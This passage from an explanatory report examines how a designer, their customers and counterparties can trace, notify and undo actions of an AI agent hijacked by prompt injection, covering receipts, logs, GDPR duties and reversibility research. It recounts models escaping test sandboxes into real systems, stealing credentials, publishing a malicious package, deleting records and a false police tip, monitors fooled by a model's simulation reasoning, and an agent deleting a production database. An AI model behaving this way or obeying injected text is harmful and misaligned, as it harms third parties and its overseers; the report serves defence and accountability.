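Regulation looks like the strongest of these, but the rules Figuera cites are aimed at AI systems and the organisations that use them. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log automatically and makes those organisations keep the logs for six months. Neither duty obviously applies to a shop or mail provider that merely receives an agent's request. Services may also worry that a signed receipt could be used against them in a dispute.

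Sello also requires a signed token that can carry the user's encryption key, and many tools don't use one. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source tool servers, in which 53 percent relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5 percent used OAuth.

### What exists so far

Sello has working code in TypeScript and Python. Developers can try the TypeScript version on their own computers with a local log, according to the documentation reproduced in Pkg Stats' *sello*, and PyPI distributes the Python version. Sello does not yet check proofs from the live Rekor log or manage services' identities in real use. Its registry of services' keys is a signed file that Figuera calls a stopgap. Ganesan has not yet built a full Agent Authenticator.

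Figuera surveys seven other systems and says that the receiving service signs in none of them. That may be too strict for Signet, because Figuera also says that its tool server signs its responses with its own key.

The most mature part is the standard for public logs. In June 2026, the IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) as a proposed standard. In this architecture, an issuer signs a statement, and a log operator checks it against published rules, adds it to the log and returns a "receipt". A SCITT receipt is the log's signed proof that it contains the statement, not a service's record of an action.

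SCITT was written for software supply chains, although its format can carry other statements. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that, as with other logs, issuers can register false statements or leave some out. They also don't cover how to revoke stolen keys, so SCITT doesn't solve the backdating problem. A companion standard for communicating with these logs was awaiting publication in July, according to the IETF's *Review request* (2026).

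The proposals for applying SCITT to agents are at a much earlier stage. Mih's proposal, last revised in November, is an individual draft, which has no formal standing and expires after six months unless renewed. Another proposal, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), has the agent's operator sign the records and an independent custodian keep the log. This arrangement has the same limits as any operator's log with an outside checkpoint.

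### Which of the eight actions would leave a receipt

None of the attacker's eight actions would leave a Sello receipt today. If the designer's mail provider, bank and shared drive all supported it, four would. Three more would depend on the shops and the supplier:

| The attacker's action | Receipt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed the customer list | Yes | The mail provider accepted the message, though the receipt wouldn't show whether the stranger read it |
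| Bought goods for $480 by debit card | Depends on the shop | A card number can't carry the designer's encryption key, so the shop would also have to accept a token |
| Bought goods for $900 by credit card | Depends on the shop | The same |
| Transferred $6,200 | Yes | The bank received the agent's token with the request |
| Sent $1,000 in stablecoins | No | The agent signed with the wallet's key and no service handled a token. The blockchain has its own public record |
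| Accepted the supply contract | Depends on the supplier | If the agent accepted by email, the mail provider's receipt would show only that a message went out |
| Deleted the shared folder | Yes | The drive service carried out the deletion |
| Created an access key | Yes | The drive service created the key |

In *attest*, Martinalli (2026) drafts a simpler alternative for purchases: a signed receipt that the buyer keeps and anyone can verify offline. It needs no public log, but if the shop sends it to the agent, a hijacked agent could delete it.

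The receipt for the access key would let the designer discover the key even if it was missing from the agent's transcript. The receipt wouldn't cover what the attacker did with the key afterwards, because requests made with the access key don't include the agent's token and so don't give the service the designer's encryption key. To cover those requests, the drive service would have to attach the designer's encryption key to every new credential an agent creates.

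## What users and affected parties are told and can ask to see

Services don't yet issue the kind of signed receipts Figuera proposes. For now, the designer depends on what the agent product displays, what its operator will export and what the law lets people request. The customers on the leaked list and the supplier with a twelve-month order are worse off because they may not know an agent was involved.

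### Three views of the same agent

The user sees an activity history, which typically contains the conversation and a summary of the agent's steps, such as the pages it opened and the files it changed. The history is meant to help the user follow the work, so it often leaves out the raw tool results, where an injected instruction would appear. Anyone logged in to the account, including an attacker, can usually delete the history.

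The operator has the transcript and much that the user never sees, such as the network addresses that requests came from and any warnings from its safety systems. Business plans usually let an administrator export part of this. On a personal plan, the user normally gets only a copy of the account's chats and settings.

The supplier, as the counterparty, sees only the acceptance it received, which came from the designer's own address with nothing to indicate that software sent it. The supplier has no account with the operator and probably doesn't know which company the operator is. It therefore depends almost entirely on the designer choosing to tell it what happened.

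### What the main products keep

The periods below come from the four companies' help pages and policies as of 2025 and early 2026. Vendors change their terms often, so anyone relying on these periods should check that they are still current.

| Product | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Chats stay until the user deletes them, then go within about 30 days. For Operator, its first browsing agent, OpenAI kept deleted chats and screenshots for up to 90 days | Enterprise administrators can export conversations through a compliance interface |
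| Claude (Anthropic) | Deleted chats go within 30 days. If the user allows training on chats, Anthropic may keep data for up to five years | Enterprise administrators can export an audit log of the last 180 days |
| Gemini (Google) | 18 months by default, which the user can change to three or 36 months. With the history switched off, up to 72 hours | Administrators can search and export conversations through Google's archive tool, Vault |
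| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Not applicable, as this is a business product | Audit entries last 180 days, or a year on the premium tier. They identify the files Copilot opened but omit the text of prompts and answers, which Microsoft stores separately |

On most of these products, deleting the conversation in which the agent went wrong also erases the operator's copy after about a month.

An audit log and a chat history also record different things. A log without the text can show that the agent opened a file at 09:05, but not that the file contained the attacker's instructions. Someone with a personal account may have the text but no separate log to check it against.

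Companies sometimes release new agents before audit logs cover them. When Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that works on the files on a user's computer, in January 2026, it warned in the documentation that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, the compliance interface or data exports. A firm that paid for an audit log therefore had none for the agent best able to change its files. The only copy of the history was on the user's machine, where a malicious package could have reached it.

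Companies may also keep data for longer or shorter than their published retention periods. In May 2025, a US judge in the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. By the time the order ended in September 2025, OpenAI had kept many users' deleted chats for longer than they had expected.

### The right of access in Europe

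Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation has about them. They can also ask why the organisation uses the data, who has received it and how long it will be kept. The organisation has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex, and the first copy is free. People don't have to give a reason, so they can use a request to prepare a legal claim.

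A log entry that links a named person to a transfer at 11:31 is personal data. If the designer works in the EU, they can therefore send access requests to the operator, the bank and the mail provider. A limited company in the same position can't, because only individuals have this right.

The leading case on access logs is *Pankki S* (C-579/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in June 2023. The claimant, an employee and customer of a Finnish bank, learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data in late 2013. He asked who they were, when they had looked and why. The bank said they had been trying to rule out a conflict of interest involving a debtor with the same surname, but it refused to name them.

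The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations. He was not entitled to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the court required his rights to be weighed against the employees' rights. It also held that the GDPR covered his request because he made it after the law began to apply, even though the consultations took place earlier.

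By the same reasoning, the designer could ask the drive service when a person or software consulted personal data in the account, and why. The court withheld employees' names to protect their privacy, a reason that doesn't apply to software. But the ruling concerned bank staff who were following instructions, so it's uncertain how far it applies to an agent that an outsider has hijacked.

The right of access also covers only data that exists, so it can't help with the drive service's downloads, which weren't logged. An organisation can withhold material if disclosing it would harm other people's rights or reveal trade secrets. Some operators remove deleted chats within a month, so the designer should also use Article 18, which lets people require an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim.

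The route is less convenient for the designer's customers. To find out what happened to their details, they normally have to ask the designer, whose agent leaked them. The GDPR places the duty to answer on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data. For client files on a business account, that is normally the designer, and the operator is a "processor" working on the designer's behalf.

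### Breach notices in Europe

Articles 33 and 34 require some notices even if nobody asks for them. The articles cover any breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, so they apply to the emailed customer list and probably to the deleted folder.

Under Article 33, the controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor must inform the controller without undue delay. The 72 hours include weekends. If the designer finds the emailed list on Wednesday afternoon, the notice is due on Saturday afternoon, probably before the designer has matched all 120 actions. The law lets the controller supply information in stages.

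Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected, but only if the risk to them is high. It makes an exception if the data was encrypted or if later measures have removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, a public announcement is enough. Accidentally disclosing a list of names and email addresses to another client might not count as high risk. But an attacker sought out the designer's list, which makes fraud more likely and gives a much stronger reason to tell the customers.

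These duties protect only personal data, so the supplier who received a false acceptance and the shops that sold the goods are not entitled to notice under either article. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notice to the authority under Article 33 only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

### The log duties of the AI Act

Figuera cites the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires automatic recording. Article 19 requires the companies that provide the systems to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisations that use them, unless other law sets a different period.

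Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use. The Act lists uses such as screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, so an assistant that answers email and pays a designer's invoices would not normally be high-risk. Even for a high-risk system, the three articles give neither the user nor a counterparty a right to see the log, though regulators can demand it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, which provides much less information than a log.

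The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, no company has to keep a log under these articles yet.

### The position in the United States

The US has no general federal equivalent of Article 15. California's privacy law lets residents ask for the personal information a business holds about them, and the business normally has 45 days to answer. But the law applies only to businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds, so it covers the large operators but not the designer. Narrower rights cover some records. For example, if a bank rejects a consumer's claim that a debit card payment was an error, federal rules let the consumer ask for the documents the bank relied on. This could help with the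 $480 purchase but not the transfer from the business account.

Every US state has a breach notification law. These laws typically apply when someone obtains a name together with a sensitive detail, such as a social security number or an account number with its access code. A list of names and email addresses usually wouldn't qualify, so the leak the designer might have to report in Germany could require no notice in much of the US.

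Other US rules require notice to someone other than the victim. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. A federal law on critical infrastructure will require reports to the government within 72 hours, but it depends on a final rule. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that key details of that rule were still uncertain in September. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, generally within 15 days. The term covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, but not a wrong payment or a leaked customer list.

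### Records nobody has to hand over

Short of a lawsuit, large parts of the evidence stay with whoever has them:

| Record | Can the user demand it? | Can a counterparty demand it? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's transcript | Only as far as the contract allows, plus personal data in the EU | No, except for personal data about themselves, normally through the user |
| The model's full reasoning | No general right, though parts may be personal data in the EU | No |
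| The operator's internal investigation and security alerts | No | No |
| The designer's bank records | Yes, for the account's own statements | No |
| Transcripts of a developer's own tests | Not applicable, since the developer is the user | No |
| The stranger's mailbox | No | No |

Some of these gaps exist for a reason. The designer's transcript contains other clients' correspondence, which the supplier shouldn't be able to read merely because it received an email. An operator that explained every security alert would also help attackers avoid triggering the next one.

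A court can order disclosure during a lawsuit, and in the *New York Times* case OpenAI had to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. But a lawsuit costs far more than the designer's $8,580 in payments would justify, and a counterparty who doesn't know that an agent acted has no reason to sue.

### Anthropic's incidents as a test of notice

Several incidents at Anthropic in 2026 tested whether affected parties are told about an agent's actions when they can't see its records. Anthropic was both the user and the operator of the agents and had the transcripts, so it should have found giving notice easier than the designer would.

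On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs had entered the real systems of three organisations. Each model had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. Another published a malicious software package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. The third scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

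Anthropic identified all three incidents on Friday 24 July and sent notices on Monday 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

The first search missed the transcripts of a fourth incident, which happened in January. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR's independent review. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic said it had notified all affected parties.

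That wording left room for less serious cases, and one came to light in October. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reported that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

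The site had marked the tip as spam, so it may have caused detectives little trouble. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and pointed out that the cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Anthropic's report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covers the tip and other actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It calls the impact minimal, but Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

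| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By early September |
| Three incidents in the first search | The earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation not yet reached |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Before 7 October | 7 October |

In the July cases, nearly all of the delay came before discovery. The notices went out at least 88 days after the earliest of the three incidents, but only three days after Anthropic identified it. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months. A duty to monitor agents and search their transcripts regularly would have shortened the July and January delays much more than a deadline that starts at discovery, like the GDPR's 72 hours, which would have made little difference.

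Even careful monitoring can miss incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted. They missed the malicious package case because the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

The first public account was also incomplete. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements, and that their reasoning was biased towards this conclusion. Much more importantly for the victim, Anthropic also reported in September that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which it had not mentioned in July.

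### What the NIST guidance offers victims

OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies also reported cases like Anthropic's, in which models escaped from test environments and entered real systems. Many of the developers' researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands more escapes over the summer, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

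*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), published in October, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The others include technical controls, monitoring, collecting evidence and shutting agents down.

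Parnes's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (3 December 2026) criticises the guidance under a summary line that it "leaves victims dangerously exposed". One of the guidance's ten practices is in fact about victims, and another is for developers to set up channels for receiving their reports. But the guidance is voluntary, so victims can't enforce any of it. A reporting channel is also useful only to victims who have noticed the damage and know which developer to contact, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed it.

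The guidance also offers little to the designer's counterparties. It defines a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions that break the operator's limits, which can include unauthorised payments. But it treats actions caused by an attacker's prompt injection as instructed, so the injection in the designer's invoice wouldn't count as the primary cause of such an incident. The supplier is left with the same unwanted contract however the incident is classified. The practices may apply to companies that deploy agents as well as those that test them, but the agencies wrote the practices mainly for developers.

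More guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists future work on collecting evidence, sharing information and dividing responsibilities between developers, deployers and users.

### Whether to notify every counterparty

The Anthropic cases are good evidence for a general duty to notify affected parties. The affected organisations had not discovered the break-ins, and their own logs may since have expired. Only the party with the transcripts could connect a strange login to an AI test. People who are warned in time can change a password, hold a shipment or ignore a false message. Users and operators have the most to lose from disclosure, which is a reason not to let them decide whether to notify.

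A duty to notify every counterparty would still go too far. The designer's agent took 112 legitimate actions during the compromise, and warning every client who received an ordinary email would cause alarm for no benefit. People who receive many warnings stop reading them, and criminals can send fake warnings that look the same. Some counterparties are the attacker or the attacker's helpers. Notifying the holder of the account that received the $6,200 would mainly give that person time to move the money.

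It's also hard to say who counts as affected. In its July account, Anthropic counted the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, but the malicious package ran on 15 systems and one model scanned about 9,000 targets. Anyone who ran the package has good reason to check their system, but notifying the owner of every scanned address would be a large task for little benefit.

Notification also raises privacy problems, because an operator might have to search its customers' private conversations to find everyone affected, and a detailed notice could reveal the user's business to strangers. If the duty to notify starts only when an operator discovers an incident, the operator can avoid it by not looking. Anthropic searched voluntarily and then faced criticism for what it found. A duty to notify therefore needs to come with a duty to keep transcripts and search them, with limits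 on what staff may read.

A narrower rule would meet most of these objections. The user or operator would have to notify a counterparty if the agent's unauthorised action changed that party's money, data, systems or obligations, or could still do so, unless there was good reason to think the counterparty was involved in the attack. For the designer's eight actions, this gives a manageable list:

| The attacker's action | Whom the designer should tell | What they can do |
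|---|---|---|
| Emailed the customer list | The customers on it | Watch for fraud in the designer's name |
| Bought goods for $480 and $900 | The card issuers and the shops | Investigate, and hold any goods not yet sent |
| Transferred $6,200 | The designer's bank, but not the account holder | Contact the receiving bank |
| Sent $1,000 in stablecoins | The company that issues the coins | Check whether it can act on the address |
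| Accepted the supply contract | The supplier | Wait before buying materials |
| Deleted the shared folder | Everyone who used it | Look for copies and stop relying on missing files |
| Created an access key | The drive service and anyone whose sensitive files the key could open | Preserve logs and change any passwords in the files |

Notifying the supplier quickly matters more than giving a complete explanation. In a first notice, the designer could give the time of the acceptance, dispute having authorised it, promise an update and ask the supplier to keep its records. The designer shouldn't state as fact that an attacker was responsible until they have matched the records, because a mistaken explanation is hard to withdraw and the supplier may later rely on it.

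## Which actions can be undone, offset or not reversed

After warning the people affected, the designer needs to work out which of the attacker's eight actions anyone can still undo. Reversal puts a system back as it was, as when the designer restores a deleted folder from the drive's bin. Compensation is a new action that offsets the earlier one without erasing it. For example, a shop that refunds a purchase still has both the sale and the refund in its books. An action is final once the system that recorded it offers no way to cancel it.

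A legal right to dispute an action is a claim against a person or an institution, and it can exist whether or not the action is final. The designer's stablecoin transfer will stay on the blockchain permanently, but who is entitled to the coins is a separate question. Restoring the folder also leaves open who pays for the day's work its users lost.

### Sagas

Database researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. This is awkward for a job that lasts hours, because the database has to keep other users away from the data until the job ends. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into short transactions and pairing each with a compensating transaction. If T stands for a step, C for its compensation, and the job fails after step j,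 the database runs:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose an online shop reserves a lamp, charges the customer's card and then finds that the delivery address doesn't exist. It refunds the card and then returns the lamp to stock.

*Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* (Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that returning a reserved lamp to stock means adding one to the stock count, not restoring the old number. Suppose the shop had ten lamps and reserved one, and another customer then reserved two, leaving seven. Adding one gives the correct count of eight, whereas writing "10" back would erase the other customer's reservation.

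Other compensations are harder to work out. Suppose an employee on $1,000 a week gets a mistaken 10 percent raise and then a genuine $5 raise, bringing the pay to $1,105. Taking 10 percent off leaves $994.50. Stonebraker and colleagues define the correct result as the one you'd get by going back to the start and running every job except the mistaken one, which here gives $1,005.

Compensation can also fail. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software developers, advises recording how to undo each step as the job runs and making every undo step safe to repeat. It adds that undoing steps in strict reverse order isn't always best and that some failures need a person to intervene. For a step that nobody can undo, such as dispensing cash, Stonebraker and colleagues advise putting it last, so that no later step can fail and require its reversal.

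This scheme fits a hijacked agent badly. The attacker chose the order of the steps, and the customer list, which nobody can get back, went out first. Nobody had prepared a compensation for any of the eight harmful actions by the designer's agent. A saga undoes one failed job, but these actions all succeeded and are mixed in with 112 legitimate ones, so reversing all 120 would destroy three days of work.

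### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes before they happen. The class depends on what the acting party could do afterwards with the authority it already has:

| Class | Criterion | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes, within a declared boundary | Reading a database record | Act alone |
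| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the acting party can write it back, and nobody outside its control has observed the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | Another action, known in advance, can bring about a state that the acting party accepts as equivalent, at a limited and predictable cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can later remove | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
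| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unbounded effort. Changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state also belong here | Creating an access key | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Emailing a customer list to a stranger | Never act alone |

An action's class depends on its worst effect, and an unknown tool counts as R4. A company can lower an action's class, for example by saving a copy before each edit, unless the action is a disclosure.

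By these definitions, only the deleted folder could belong in R1, and only if the designer can restore it from an intact copy without help. Undoing the payments or the contract requires someone else's cooperation, so they are R3 at best.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 in R0, 115 in R4 and 88 in the three classes in between. These labels are drafts made with AI help. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. The reviewed sample included all 31 tools in R1, and only one kept that label. The review wasn't independent, but it suggests that people too readily assume an action's effects can be restored.

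### Existing labels and a replay of recorded runs

The Model Context Protocol lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the two, and found that 363 matched and 118 differed. The existing labels have no way to express compensation, so they missed every R2 tool. More worryingly, ten tools that the draft registry puts in R4 were labelled read-only. Both sets of labels are judgements, so a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong.

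To measure what difference the classes would make, the researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, and counted where the software would have stopped to ask a person. Attacks had succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. A simple rule of asking a person before any change would have paused 18 of those 29 actions. The researchers' software would have paused all 29, because once an agent has read any data, the software treats every later call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading instead of a possible way to leak data, their software would have paused only 18.

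The extra protection added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, but there were already 1,895. Of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without interrupting anyone. The replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

*POLAR*, by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), looks for a way back before the agent acts. It assembles a sequence of undo steps from a hand-written list, scores each from 0 to 1, and gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step:

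score = min(score of each undo step)

POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.8, so it would block steps scored 1, 0.9 and 0, which have a combined score of 0. Average performance on customer-service tasks rose in eight of 18 combinations of model and subject area, but often fell with stronger models. Blocking every action that has no clear way to be undone also blocks many actions that the user wanted.

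### Undo commands that left something behind

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo commands do what people expect. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, undoing an ordinary saved change worked. When the agent had saved its change in the middle of merging two versions, the same command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. In SQLite, a small database, removing a newly created table sometimes left an empty internal table behind. A command to roll back an update did nothing, because the database had already made the update permanent.

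Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The researchers had to test Safari by a different method, so the browser itself may not explain the difference.

### When somebody has edited the file since

An undo can restore the earlier state perfectly and still do damage. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a text file and a second person sometimes changed it afterwards. The researchers then tried three ways to remove the agent's edit, on four versions of the file:

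| Later change | Put the whole saved copy back | Put it back only if nobody has changed the file | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Another paragraph | Erased the later work | Left the file for a person | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later work |
| The same line | Erased the later work | Left the file for a person | Left the file for a person |

A three-way merge compares the copy saved before the agent's edits, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only what the agent changed. If the agent and a later edit both changed the same line, the program can't determine which words to keep.

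Undoing an agent's changes to a database or code can also erase other people's later work. Deleting a table the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, but it erased a row that somebody had since added. In Git, moving the branch back one commit removed a colleague's later commit and left the agent's in place. Checking for later changes prevented both losses, but a person then had to complete the reversal. The designer should copy the current files before restoring anything, so that a mistaken restore can be undone.

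### When the backup was within the agent's reach

In late April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a single request deleted both the data and its backups, because the hosting company, Railway, stored them in the same volume. The newest backup elsewhere was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

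Luckily for PocketOS, Railway had separate disaster backups that the agent couldn't reach, and it recovered the data from them. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes it as apparently complete and reports that Railway now allows 48 hours to undo deletions made through its programming interface.

Customers can't count on such a rescue. In a later support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer docrocket-mad asked for help after deleting data from inside a database. The reply was that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer pointed to the PocketOS rescue and asked Railway to pass the case to an engineer. A delay on deleting whole volumes wouldn't have helped, because only the volume's contents had been deleted.

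*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, a 2026 study, tested attacks on agents' own files. When an attack also destroyed the agent's backups, only copies stored outside the agent's reach survived. Restoring those copies worked, but it also removed a legitimate update made since the backup.

Backups also expire. Railway keeps scheduled daily copies for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. The designer's compromise lasted 73 hours, so a daily copy from before Monday 09:00 would still exist on Thursday. If nobody had noticed for ten days, the newest clean copy might be a weekly one, and restoring it would lose more legitimate work.

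### When later honest work depends on the bad action

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, call a transaction dependent if it read data written by the transaction being undone. Undoing every dependent transaction can spread without limit, so they use a compensating transaction to repair the data while leaving the dependent transactions in place. In their example, a customer returns goods after the sale has caused the shop to order more stock. The shop has to decide whether to cancel that order, because a database can't make that business decision.

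Suppose the attacker's supply contract set a price of $12 a unit for materials that cost the designer $20 elsewhere. The agent then did three honest pieces of work:

| Action | Relies on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accepted the contract for the attacker | | |
| 2. Entered $12 in the designer's cost sheet | Action 1 | The entry names the contract |
| 3. Emailed Client A a quote with 50 units at $12 | Action 2 | The quote links to that entry |
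| 4. Emailed Client B a quote with $800 for 40 units | Possibly action 2 | The agent opened the sheet, but the log doesn't show which price it used |

As a graph, this has a certain link from 1 to 2, a certain link from 2 to 3, and an uncertain link from 2 to 4. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes how to search such a graph twice. Following only the certain links from action 1 gives the set D of actions that are definitely affected. Following the uncertain links too gives the set P of actions that may be affected. Taking D away from P leaves the actions that somebody has to check:

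D = {2, 3}

P = {2, 3, 4}

P \ D = {4}

Client B's quote is fine, because 40 units at the old price of $20 come to $800. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) explains a similar, old database method called Delete and Rederive, which removes everything that might be affected, then puts back whatever still has support from elsewhere. That is safe for database entries, but the designer can't withdraw an email and then put it back, so it makes sense to check before telling Client B anything.

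Client A's quote allows $600 for materials that would cost $1,000 without the contract. The designer should warn Client A immediately, without waiting for legal advice on whether they can get out of the contract, then correct the cost sheet, and then send a new quote. If the designer decides to keep the contract because $12 is a good price, all three later actions can stand.

The graph covers only the links that somebody has found. Client A may already have promised its own customer a price, and that promise would not appear in the designer's records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone who claims to have recovered from an incident should list which dependent items they repaired and tested, and which they couldn't reach.

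### Six kinds of action

The time limits below are typical ones as of 2025, and providers can change them.

| Action | Who can reverse it | How long they have | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | The user, from the service's bin. After that, an administrator or the provider may have a copy | 30 days in Google Drive's bin, then 25 days for a business administrator. The user's time ends early if the agent empties the bin | A gap for any work since the last copy |
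| Sending an email | The sender, before it leaves the mail provider | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail | The recipient's copy and anything forwarded |
| Disclosing a secret | Nobody, but the owner can replace a password or key | No deadline, but replacement prevents only later misuse | Whatever someone took with the old secret |
| Publishing code | The publisher or the hosting site can withdraw it | 72 hours on npm, the main JavaScript package site, if no other package depends on it. Stricter conditions apply later | Downloads, copies on other sites and installed software |
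| Creating an access key | The account's owner or an administrator can disable it | Any time | Files copied with it and any further keys its holder created |
| Sending coins on a blockchain | The sender can sometimes replace a transfer that is still waiting. Afterwards only the recipient can send the coins back | Often seconds, sometimes minutes | A permanent public record |

Researchers disagree about whether a sent email can be offset. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes it as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. The difference matters less once you consider what the email contains, because a correction can repair a wrong meeting time if it arrives before the meeting but can't remove a customer list from a stranger's mailbox.

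Replacing a disclosed password makes the old one useless, but customers can't replace their names and past orders. Published code is even harder to contain because other people's computers may run it automatically, as 15 systems did with the malicious package from Anthropic's tests. If the code contains a password, the owner should replace the password as well as withdraw the code, since someone may already have copied the password.

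An access key is the easiest of the six to deal with once somebody has found it, but disabling it doesn't bring back copied files.

Blockchain transfers become final in stages. A new transfer waits until the network includes it in a block, and during that time the sender may be able to replace it by offering a higher fee. On Bitcoin, each later block makes a reversal less likely, and many recipients wait for six blocks, or about an hour. Ethereum has a more definite point, normally reached after two rounds of 32 blocks at 12 seconds each:

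2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Reversing a transfer after that would require participants to forfeit at least a third of all the coins deposited to secure the network. The designer noticed the attack after two days, far too late to replace the transfer. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze coins at an address, which stops the recipient from moving them but doesn't return them. A wallet key can't be revoked, so the designer has to move any remaining coins to a new wallet before the attacker takes them.

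### What recovery tools can restore

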